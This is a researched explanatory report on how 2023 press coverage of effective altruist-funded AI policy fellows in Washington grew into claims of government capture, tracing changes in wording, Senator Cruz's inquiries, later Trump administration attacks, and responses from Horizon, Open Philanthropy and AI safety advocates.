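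Companies and their executives also spend money on election campaigns, which lobbying totals don't include. By February 2026, a group called Leading the Future had $125 million, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). It was spending against candidates such as Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. Meta was funding groups that had $65 million, and Anthropic was funding one that had $20 million.

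Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, because Anthropic lobbied on export controls and AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and had already spent more on lobbying that year than in all of 2025. Many people in AI safety would object to having Anthropic counted on their side. Even if all its lobbying that quarter is counted as AI safety lobbying, Meta alone spent three times as much.

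## How did the reports become a claim that effective altruists had captured the government?

The claim grew mostly through changes of wording. Between October 2023 and September 2024, people who retold Politico's stories replaced references to a foundation with "Silicon Valley" and then with AI companies. They also described fellows as secret, although the fellows' biographies were on a public website. Few added new evidence. Senator Ted Cruz then used the stories to attack Biden's executive order for reasons the first critics would have rejected, and by September 2026 Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name.

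### How the wording changed

Some people were suspicious of effective altruism before Politico's stories. In December 2022, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru (2022) wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the movement had gained "alarming levels of influence" and was driving the research agenda in AI. She was writing about research rather than government. Ten months later, Politico gave people who shared her view an example from Washington, with names and sums of money.

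The finance and politics blog Naked Capitalism used much harsher words than Politico had. Its *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) said that Open Philanthropy's money was "being laundered through" Horizon. Laundering means hiding where dirty money came from, but Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship under its own name. The blog's milder complaint, that Horizon added "another layer of indirection", was fair.

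In Fortune, Lazzaro shifted responsibility to "Silicon Valley forces", which she wrote were trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside". She then cited the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on lobbying in 2022. A reader could easily mistake the fellows for part of those companies' lobbying.

Politico exaggerated too. Its article *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published that December, described a "small army of adherents" to effective altruism that was "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. Politico had much better evidence by then than in October, because RAND had acknowledged helping with the executive order. But helping with part of one order falls far short of showing that effective altruists dominated Congress's approach too.

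By March 2024 some writers were treating people who agreed with effective altruists as members of the movement. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described a "wide web" of people connected with effective altruism. Its examples included a State Department-funded report whose proposals resembled the movement's, although one of the report's authors denied being an effective altruist. The article also mentioned that Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 15 percent, though an official can worry about AI without a foundation's influence.

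The Daily Beast later corrected its account of RAND's role, and the article now says that RAND "helped consult and guide" the order. But the editor's note is so badly worded that it could be read to mean RAND drafted the whole order.

Politico wrongly applied the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to Congress. Lazzaro repeated the error, and it appeared again in the Washington Examiner in November 2025, which suggests that little checking went on. Cruz was more careful and applied the Act only to federal agencies, but his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) made the largest change of all by shifting the claim from donors to companies.

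| Date | Who | Wording | Where it departs from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2023 | Politico | "closely tied to a powerful influence network" | Fair, since the fellows shared a funder. The headline, that the network "took over Washington", was not. |
| 17 October 2023 | Lazzaro, Fortune | "covertly wielding influence" | Horizon had announced its fellows and published their biographies. |
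| October 2023 | Naked Capitalism | "infiltrates"; "laundered" | Open Philanthropy had publicly advertised the programme. |
| December 2023 | Politico, *DC vs. Silicon Valley* | "small army"; "dominating" | Politico had shown access, and help with drafting one order. |
| March 2024 | New York Post | "secretly placing followers" in Biden's White House | The placements were not secret, and some fellows were sceptical of the movement. |
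| March 2024 | The Daily Beast | "infiltrated" | Some of its examples were officials who merely shared a worry. |
| July 2024 | Cruz, Senate Commerce Committee | "large AI technology companies" | The money he described came from two wealthy men and their philanthropies. |
| September 2024 | Cruz, Senate Commerce Committee | "the charitable arm of these AI companies" | Moskovitz and Tuna supplied most of the money. OpenAI had received a grant from the foundation. |
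| September 2025 | Fox News | "infiltrate" | The word came from an unnamed former official describing a speech about taking government jobs. |
| November 2025 | Washington Examiner | "small army of fellows" | It counted fifteen placements in congressional offices over several years. |

### The reported revolt over Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that staff at NIST were threatening to resign because the agency was about to appoint Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. Christiano had run a research team at OpenAI and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He was also known for estimating about a 50 percent chance that AI development would end in "doom".

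VentureBeat based the report on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, so the size of the "revolt" is unclear from the report. According to the sources, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had personally ordered the appointment, and staff feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat had asked Raimondo and Christiano for comment but had no reply when it published.

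The only named source was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Biden's order had given the institute. But he understood why scientists used to careful measurement might be nervous about testing for "hypothetical risks", and he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it was going to make NIST's best people leave. On X he wrote that people should celebrate a quick hire, because the order's deadlines required one.

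The following week the Daily Beast called the dispute a "mutiny". NIST still appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April. An Ars Technica article reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* called VentureBeat's report "controversial" and the staff's opposition a rumour. Some NIST scientists may well have objected, particularly after Congress had complained about the agency's plans for AI safety grants, but the word of two unnamed people is not enough to establish that there was a revolt.

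Slashdot's headline was also wrong about Christiano's job, since the institute's director was Elizabeth Kelly. Cruz made the same mistake that July, when he called Christiano the institute's head in a footnote and cited Christiano's time at OpenAI as an example of officials' ties to the industry.

Christiano's beliefs got most of the attention, but his personal connections were a more ordinary reason for concern. He had once advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Dario Amodei, who by then ran one of the companies whose models the institute was supposed to help make safe.

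### Cruz's letters to four agencies

On 1 July 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Transportation Department. Biden's order had given agencies more than 100 tasks. In April the White House had announced that the agencies had finished every task due within 180 days, although they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz asked who had done the work and suggested that the answer "may be" staff on loan under the 1970 Act.

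It was reasonable to ask this, but the inference was weak because many of the tasks were reports, meetings and guidance that existing employees could handle. Cruz himself mentioned that agencies might have added to their employees' duties or paused other projects.

He also wrote that the Act let agencies get talent "at no cost". But he noted in his own letter to the NSF that the agency had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 such positions. The NSF would not have needed that money if outside employers had been paying for everyone.

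Cruz relied heavily on press reports. He cited Politico's October 2023 story for the charge that fellows were shaping policy to suit their funders. He also cited two earlier Politico stories about Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose philanthropy had helped pay for staff in the White House science office. He repeated the New York Post's claim that Dustin Moskovitz was using the Act to pay "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments.

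The Post's claim had some basis. Horizon did place fellows in the White House and at both departments, and its early money came from donors linked to Open Philanthropy. But Cruz then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration from the inside. Schmidt no longer ran Google, and Moskovitz had left Facebook long before. Both men's investments in AI companies are a good reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but they do not make the men's grants company spending.

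The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, which announced the letters, now described the donors as "Big Tech companies". Such companies had helped pay for the AI fellows in the special AAAS group of 2023. But those fellows worked in the Senate, two of them in Republican offices, so the example would have been little use against Biden.

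Cruz gave the agencies until 15 July to send him lists of borrowed staff and copies of the agreements covering them. The government had no complete central record of these assignments, so full answers would have been useful whatever they showed. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* said the letters could be the start of a long investigation if Republicans won the Senate that November.

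Republicans did win, and Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025. That month Trump revoked the order, which removed the main reason for the inquiry. The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in April 2026. It quoted the suspicions in Cruz's 2024 letters but no answers to them, and Cruz's office did not reply to its questions.

### His letter to RAND

Cruz wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024. Much of his case about the executive order came from Politico's report of December 2023, and he was right that RAND had helped draft the order. He added allegations that RAND was close to companies that would benefit from the order and that it had helped the government censor Americans.

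Cruz's letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website names Matheny as one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but he had left nine months earlier. Cruz also pointed out that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. These were real connections to two leading AI companies, though both had ended by the time Cruz wrote.

Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". A company's charitable arm gives away the company's money, but Open Philanthropy's money came mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and some of it had gone to OpenAI. Cruz cited another Politico story, from February 2024, about "AI doomsayers funded by billionaires", but that headline refers to billionaires rather than companies.

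The censorship charge had little to do with Open Philanthropy. Cruz listed two contracts, from 2021 and 2022, under which the Department of Homeland Security paid RAND to research false information. He also quoted an April 2024 RAND paper that suggested requirements for "basic content moderation regimes". People who oppose government involvement in moderating speech could fairly object to that paper, but Cruz did not show that the foundation had paid for any of this work or that the same researchers had helped with the order.

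Section 4 of the order, which Cruz described as a "plan to control speech", was mostly about security. The part closest to speech was a request for guidance on labelling AI-generated images and text, and labelling does not stop anyone from publishing.

RAND had until 27 September to explain its role and name everyone who had worked on the order. Cruz also invited whistleblowers to contact his office. Matheny was still running RAND in 2026. Fox News and the Washington Examiner later wrote about him without citing any reply to the letter.

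### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The third inquiry was the most serious legally because it involved a possible breach of federal law. On 21 November 2024 Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to look into whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign organisation or government to register with the Justice Department.

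In the passages reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, Cruz based the allegation largely on GovAI's activities in the United States. GovAI was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. It had also sent comments to US agencies, lobbied in Washington through its staff, and taken part in a Senate AI Insight Forum. NIST had cited its work several times in draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. GovAI's leaders were mostly in Britain, and Cruz called its American branch a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office.

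These facts show a foreign think tank trying to influence American policy. Whether it had to register would depend on who was acting for whom. Cruz described GovAI as the foreign principal, the party that an agent works for, but concluded that GovAI itself should register. The agent would most naturally be its American branch or its lobbyists. He claimed that GovAI and the British government worked together, but not that the government was giving GovAI orders.

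The passages cite no press reports and do not mention effective altruism. Cruz complained that GovAI wanted European-style regulation and focused on "left-wing social policy", because it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. That is an odd description of a group that was holding a conference on preventing "severe risks" from the most advanced models.

GovAI told FedScoop that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department had not said whether it would answer by Cruz's 12 December deadline, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*.

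Two years later, on 13 November, GovAI (2026) announced that it had opened a permanent office in Washington and hoped to increase its US policy research team from five people to dozens. The letter evidently did not drive the organisation away, though the expansion does not settle the legal question.

### How the complaint changed sides

The critics in Politico's first story wanted more regulation of AI companies. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that talk of extinction would push bias, privacy and civil rights off the agenda. Cruz objected to the same order partly because it covered those subjects. He told the NSF that "algorithmic discrimination" was an "alarmist phrase" meant to justify policing AI, and he complained to RAND about NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards".

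Cruz was therefore relying on an article in which Venkatasubramanian was a leading critic, while attacking the kind of policy Venkatasubramanian had helped the White House write.

Both sides could blame the same network because Biden's order covered both catastrophic risk and present harms, and the administration used the word "safety" for both. In his letter to RAND, Cruz quoted Vice President Kamala Harris describing false information as one of the "greatest threats to democracy" at the world's first AI safety summit. Many of the first critics would have welcomed a vice president treating false information as an AI safety issue, but Cruz took it as evidence that "safety" meant censorship.

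In September 2025, Fox News mixed up the two kinds of risk in the same way. Its article said the order mirrored the goals of effective altruists, then quoted a passage about fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, which were the harms critics had accused effective altruists of neglecting.

Republicans kept one part of the original complaint. Raji had warned that licensing would protect the largest AI companies from competition, and Cruz wrote that the order would protect "powerful and established AI companies". Small companies' interests appealed to both parties, but civil rights rules for algorithms mostly did not.

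Conservative outlets had picked up Politico's story within days, and Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee had complained together about NIST, so the criticism did not simply move from the left to the right. But after Cruz's letters, most of the prominent people claiming that effective altruists had captured the government were trying to stop regulation.

### Fox News, the Washington Examiner and David Sacks

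Fox News added one piece of evidence to the earlier retellings, a 2017 speech that Matheny gave to effective altruists when he directed the intelligence community's research agency. He said that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" that they should be picking, and that even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence". He also recommended think tanks and government contractors as ways to have influence from outside.

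Matheny's speech is better evidence of intent than anything in the Horizon fellows' biographies, because he openly told members of the movement to seek influence in government. But it is much weaker evidence of a takeover, since people in many causes encourage their supporters to go into public service, and Matheny did not tell his audience to hide their views.

The word "infiltrate" came from a former Defense Department official whom Fox News did not name. The official said Matheny had been "very deliberate" about putting people who shared his fears into government, but the article did not name anyone he had placed. RAND replied that Matheny believed in "a wide range of views" and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

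The Washington Examiner did more reporting of its own. It included Horizon's reply in a November 2025 article on the institute, and in an April 2026 article on Buchanan it cautioned that his ties to a think tank did not mean that donors were "dictating" his opinions. The headlines were less careful. One said that Horizon had "secured influence", and the other said that a nonprofit had "shaped Biden-era AI policy".

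The newspaper also changed a quotation from Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a critic of the fellowships since 2023. Its November article quoted him as saying that "[the] AI [industry]" was putting its staff into Congress. The brackets show that the newspaper supplied the word "industry", although the article was about fellows whose programme a foundation had started.

By then the capture claim had an advocate in the White House, David Sacks. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that he held the company "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks had spent years investing in technology companies, so he was not a neutral judge of regulation either.

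In November he widened the charge to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* his claim that effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. He took the figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor.

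Weiss-Blatt's work supports the claim that the field depended on a few rich people. But Sacks treated her total as "propaganda money", although it covered efforts to study or reduce the risk, which can include technical research on AI models.

Sacks cited polling as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is very weak evidence of what American donors achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the donors did not talk about.

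By March 2026, after leaving his White House job, Sacks had softened one part of the accusation. On a podcast quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, he conceded that Anthropic might be acting out of ideology. He still called it regulatory capture "regardless", because he thought that requiring permission to release models or sell chips would help big companies keep newcomers out. Raji had said almost exactly the same about licensing in 2023. This claim is easier to defend than the claim of a secret plot, because it depends on what a rule would do rather than on what anyone intended.

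That May, the New York Post shifted the focus from government offices to newsrooms. *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), a blog's copy of the article, describes a "progressive cult-like movement" that had "embedded" more than 80 journalists at major news organisations. In 2023, Naked Capitalism had accused the same movement of infiltrating Congress to benefit Silicon Valley.

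### The Trump administration's campaign in September 2026

In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others warned about catastrophic risks from AI, and several prominent people called for slower development. Trump rejected the idea, comparing fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments and telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "The whole thing is a hoax", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

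Trump administration officials blamed effective altruism. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists "as the enemy".

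This accusation differed from the one in 2023. Politico had described people working inside the government, while Hegseth and Michael were in charge of a large part of the government and were describing opponents outside it. They also used the movement's name for a much larger group. Altman runs the company that many people in AI safety criticise most, and Scribner noted that Amodei had never identified as an effective altruist, although Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement.

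Forlini argued that opponents of regulation were trying to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turned into laws. Effective altruists were a convenient target because, according to a 2024 survey, about 70 percent of them leaned left and most were young, white, male and highly educated. Forlini's explanation is plausible, though some officials may also sincerely believe that slowing down would let China win. The administration had not dismissed every risk. In June, Trump had asked companies to let the government assess their most advanced models before release.

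The campaign may not have persuaded the public. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll cannot show whether the donors' money caused this concern, as Sacks could argue, because the heads of the leading AI companies had also just warned the public about the risk.

Attention then shifted to Amodei. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by Trump's allies to make him the face of AI "doomerism". The Washington Examiner had already linked groups that warned about AI to "allies" of Anthropic in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). At the end of the month, the newspaper published *Effective altruism* (Carroll, 2026), whose headline called the movement "the atheist religion of the global tech elite".

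In late October the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) described a network of political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Most political campaigns involve planning, so the word "premeditated" makes ordinary advocacy sound sinister. By 2026 many AI safety groups were openly campaigning for stricter rules.

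Three weeks later, Williams (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Williams argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies, and too willing to hand the future to AI, to lead the resistance to those companies.

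## How did effective altruists and AI safety groups respond?

Effective altruists disagreed about whether the press had treated them fairly, and two insiders said they were glad Politico had published its stories. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied pushing particular policies, though Horizon said little about who funded its work. AI safety groups argued over whether to keep advising officials quietly or to tell the public how worried they were, and some began to lobby Congress openly.

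### The argument on the EA Forum

One EA Forum discussion of Politico's October 2023 story drew only eight comments, but they included the main arguments on both sides. The first commenter thought Politico had held the movement's critics to "a much lower standard" than its defenders. Another complained, fairly, that Politico had answered Mike Levine's argument about licensing by reporting that many AI experts disagreed, without giving much of their reasoning.

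Some commenters also objected to Suresh Venkatasubramanian's questions about how likely an AI catastrophe was and how anyone could know. They said effective altruists had written a great deal about both questions, and that a reporter could have found this work in a few minutes. But that literature, though large, could not establish how likely a catastrophe was.

Others thought some of Politico's criticism was fair. One commenter called it "a very reasonable thing to say" that Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and family ties created a conflict of interest. The commenter also guessed, with about 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would look no worse than other foundations and companies trying to influence Congress, and asked for evidence either way. The contractor-funded fellowships in Senator Lamar Alexander's office, which POGO had criticised years earlier, support that guess.

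Another commenter blamed the movement for explaining itself badly, saying that its posts about AI risk were full of jargon and assumed readers already accepted the basic argument. The commenter wrote that journalists might put an unfriendly slant on Open Philanthropy's money and its influence in Congress, but that both were real. The commenter also complained that forum users voted down uncomfortable questions about AI safety, which would do little to help a journalist who came to the forum to understand the movement.

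In May 2024, Brendan Bordelon reported on the campaign by IBM, Meta and others against strict AI rules. A forum user noticed that he treated industry lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious". The headlines support this, since Politico wrote that a philanthropy-backed network "took over Washington" but never wrote that about IBM. However, Bordelon had also investigated the AI companies that helped pay for Senate fellows, and he quoted critics who called this a conflict of interest.

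### Hidden ties

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), two people who knew the network well discussed the stories on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Oliver Habryka, who helped run the forum, said he had been "kind of happy about the Politico pieces". OliviaJ, a user who had moved to Washington, was also glad, but wished that people had disclosed their connections themselves before being "found out".

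Habryka had often heard that effective altruists in Washington recruited one another for important policy jobs and asked recruits to keep their personal connections "on the down-low". He had also heard that they punished people who talked openly about who knew whom. His evidence was second-hand, and he named no people or offices. OliviaJ had some direct experience, though with people outside Washington. A few people in AI governance had told her they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked, and wanted her to do the same.

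This is better evidence of secrecy than anything in the press reports. Horizon published its fellows' biographies, but a biography can leave out friendships, and some people in the network apparently wanted to hide their friendships.

Habryka also criticised Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. A senator who had already mentioned "apocalyptic risks" from AI asked Matheny how likely they were and how soon they might come. Matheny replied that he didn't know, which Habryka thought was evasive. The answer may have been true, since nobody had a reliable estimate, but Matheny could have told the senator how worried he was.

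Habryka and OliviaJ also discussed when people may reasonably hide their connections. Habryka accepted secrecy when exposure would lead to plainly unjust treatment, as it would for a dissident under a dictatorship. He did not think effective altruists could claim this after FTX collapsed. Sam Bankman-Fried had lobbied for cryptocurrency rules that Habryka believed would have protected FTX from competition, and Habryka could not clearly distinguish Bankman-Fried's methods from those of other effective altruists in Washington. OliviaJ was more sympathetic to people who kept quiet. She thought they could avoid mentioning the movement as long as they answered direct questions honestly and did not ask others to cover for them.

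Habryka feared a "McCarthy-esque" reaction once the public noticed how much power a close-knit group had gained. He expected people to become paranoid because they would be unable to tell who belonged to it. The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruists in September 2026 somewhat resemble the reaction he feared, but they followed very public warnings about AI and calls to slow it down, so more openness in 2023 might not have prevented them.

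Habryka wanted someone to publish a detailed account of the network in Washington that named people and organisations. He doubted he could write it himself, because he had promised to keep too many secrets and expected it to make him enemies. OliviaJ worried that such an account could damage good policy work.

A reader who commented on the conversation recalled worrying, from about 2018 to 2021, that effective altruists were trying to get into positions of power without knowing which policies they would support once they got there. This fits badly with the idea of a planned takeover but is consistent with Open Philanthropy's 2019 account of its grant to CSET, in which staff worried that regulation might be premature.

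### Horizon's defence and its donors

In an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy on 30 November 2023, seven weeks after Politico's first story, Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon argued that society could not leave companies to govern AI by themselves and that government needed independent experts to do its part. Horizon kept its salaries well below those at technology companies, partly to attract people who would later accept a government salary.

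He also admitted that fellowships were "not a long-term solution by themselves", because government needed permanent experts and the programmes were too small to supply them. Critics of congressional fellowships said much the same. Horizon had also begun to help people who were not fellows. It had run a weekend biosecurity workshop in Washington with Brown University's Pandemic Center, and offered career coaching and a new advice website. Zwetsloot said this work had reached a few hundred people in about a year.

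Horizon told the Washington Examiner in November 2025 that its fellows held a wide range of political views, "as do our many donors". Its placements support the claim about fellows, since it had placed them with both parties in Congress and at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Horizon's claim that its donors are politically varied is harder to check. Grantable lists 11 funders that gave Horizon $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024, slightly more than Horizon's total reported income for those years. By these figures, almost half of the money came through two organisations that manage donor-advised funds, so outsiders cannot tell how politically varied the original donors are.

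The press coverage does not seem to have led Horizon to disclose much more. In 2023 the Chronicle named two supporters besides Open Philanthropy, the Maurice Amado Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but did not report how much they gave. Horizon named no donors in its statement to the Washington Examiner two years later.

US charities generally do not have to publish their donors' names, so this was legal. It was still a poor answer to critics whose main complaint was that voters could not see who paid for congressional staff. Horizon could have asked its largest donors for permission to name them.

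### Open Philanthropy's defence

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, gave a fuller defence in *lukeprog's Quick takes* in November 2024, trying to correct misconceptions about the foundation among effective altruists and the wider public. He wrote that its AI teams "spend almost no time directly advocating for specific policy ideas". He said they mostly paid to train people and produce basic knowledge, and that their grantees often supported opposing policies.

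Although Muehlhauser had sat on Anthropic's board, he wrote that the leading AI companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity" and that their precautions were inadequate. He wanted "substantial regulatory guardrails", and said the foundation's grantees regularly proposed rules that nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose. These statements are difficult to reconcile with the claim that the foundation was a front for the industry.

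It confirms that one of the officials who chose the foundation's AI policy grants wanted strict regulation. Paying a wide range of experts gives a funder less control than hiring a lobbyist to promote one bill. But the funder still decides which experts can afford to work on AI policy full-time, and can influence the debate that way without advocating anything itself.

Muehlhauser also answered the charge of political bias. He wrote that almost all of the foundation's US work on AI was nonpartisan or bipartisan, but that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre. He therefore thought work with conservatives was especially urgent, and said he regularly recommended such projects to several donors.

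A reader noticed that Muehlhauser had not said whether Good Ventures was one of those donors. Muehlhauser then acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He added that it did pay for plenty of work with Republicans, including work by Horizon fellows, and that there was a shortage of good conservative projects, not of money for them.

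Another commenter was unpersuaded and offered to bet that Good Ventures still supplied more than 90 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. If so, a project that Good Ventures would not support would have few other sources of funding. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, particularly for his own team.

### Distance from the label

Some people left the movement or played down their ties to it because of its bad reputation. Daniel Colson of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute was already distancing himself when Matsakis wrote about him in October 2023. This was before most of the Washington coverage, and Matsakis linked it to the FTX scandal.

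People had good reasons for leaving the movement as well as self-serving ones. Habryka thought many had genuine concerns about it and were right to keep their distance. OliviaJ found several of the usual criticisms fair, including those about conflicts of interest with OpenAI and Anthropic, but rejected the idea that effective altruists served billionaires' selfish interests. She sympathised with people who hid their connections because journalists tended to mention FTX and leave out the good the movement had done.

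The most prominent change was Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving. Its communications director explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that the organisation had worked mainly as outside staff for Good Ventures for most of its history, but now ran funds with many donors, including one of over $125 million to reduce lead poisoning and one of over $120 million to speed up economic growth. Many people still thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same, and others confused it with better-known organisations.

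The word "open" had also become a worse fit. In its early years, the foundation published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and even wrote about the possible downsides of new hires. As it grew, it found that this "radical transparency didn't scale well".

The communications director did not mention effective altruism or the press. The leadership team discussed a new name in February 2025, well over a year after Politico's first stories and several months before David Sacks accused effective altruist billionaires of turning Americans against AI. The team planned to keep the old name if it could not find one it liked better, which does not suggest it was desperate to escape the organisation's reputation. The organisation's stated reasons are enough to explain the change, though a group looking for new donors might well prefer a name without a history of bad press.

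Coefficient Giving also kept the movement's ideas. It said its mission was unchanged and that the "efficient" in its name referred to its unusual focus on cost-effectiveness, which is central to effective altruism.

The foundation's new website could make its grants harder to follow. Reporters had used the foundation's published records to trace its money in Washington. The old site had one central grants database, while the new one shows featured grants separately for each fund. But each fund's page also names the donors who agree to be listed, which could make the money easier to trace than Horizon's.

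### Quiet advice or public campaigning?

Eleven days after Politico's first story, the campaigners Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of lying. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) argued that many people privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, but publicly supported milder measures to seem reasonable. They considered it lying to deliberately leave people with a false impression, even if every sentence was true.

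They thought this was a bad strategy as well as a moral failing. When respected researchers supported only mild measures, politicians concluded that anyone who wanted a complete stop was an extremist, which made it harder for other people to call for one. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. They believed companies were using these policies to make continued development look safe.

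Paul Christiano, who was accused of the "loudest silence", replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the danger, but he expected governments to need clearer evidence before they accepted the drawbacks of delay.

Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thought Leahy and Alfour had misunderstood their opponents' beliefs. Many of them expected good regulation to bring the risk below 10 percent without a complete stop, so they were not hiding their real views. He also noted that "pause" could mean several things. Stopping companies from training larger models might achieve little if chips and software kept improving, while stopping chip production would be extremely hard.

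A reader on the EA Forum compared the issue to the minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, but would be dishonest to hide the preference for $20. The comparison fits AI policy well, since a researcher may support reporting requirements as a first step towards licensing, but should disclose that aim if a senator asks.

Leahy and Alfour's side was not always open either. A group called Control AI sent a truck around London's Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano's estimates of the chance of disaster. The group did not at first say on its website who was behind the campaign, and later listed a Conjecture employee as its director. Habryka said Alfour had also pressed LessWrong to delete criticism of OpenAI because it would make diplomacy with the company harder. OliviaJ, a former Conjecture employee, had heard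 a somewhat different version. These incidents make the two men less convincing as judges of other people's honesty, but their argument could still be right.

Part of the dispute was about how officials would react to talk of extinction. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discussed the 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus had with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety. Most of the staff had no firm opinion and were grateful to anyone who could explain what a language model was, and some were already worried, though Orpheus had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction.

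Only about one office in ten wanted to introduce AI legislation or play a large part in someone else's. Orpheus counted roughly four staff members who cared a lot about extinction and could help move a bill forward. Orpheus also warned that staff are supposed to be polite to visitors, so a friendly meeting proves little. OliviaJ had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they raised existential risk.

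Orpheus consulted between 10 and 20 people in AI governance before going to Washington, and one prominent figure advised against going. The vast majority of the people Orpheus asked about this work had never spoken to congressional staff. Orpheus found that the culture discouraged directness, and Orpheus usually mentioned the loss of human control over AI only as one danger in a longer list.

This account is useful evidence against the capture claim. Orpheus thought people overestimated how much was happening behind the scenes, especially in Congress, and wrote "I don't think anyone has the ball". Someone new to Washington could easily have missed private conversations between senators and their senior aides, but a network that controlled AI policy would presumably have sent more of its experts to talk to Congress.

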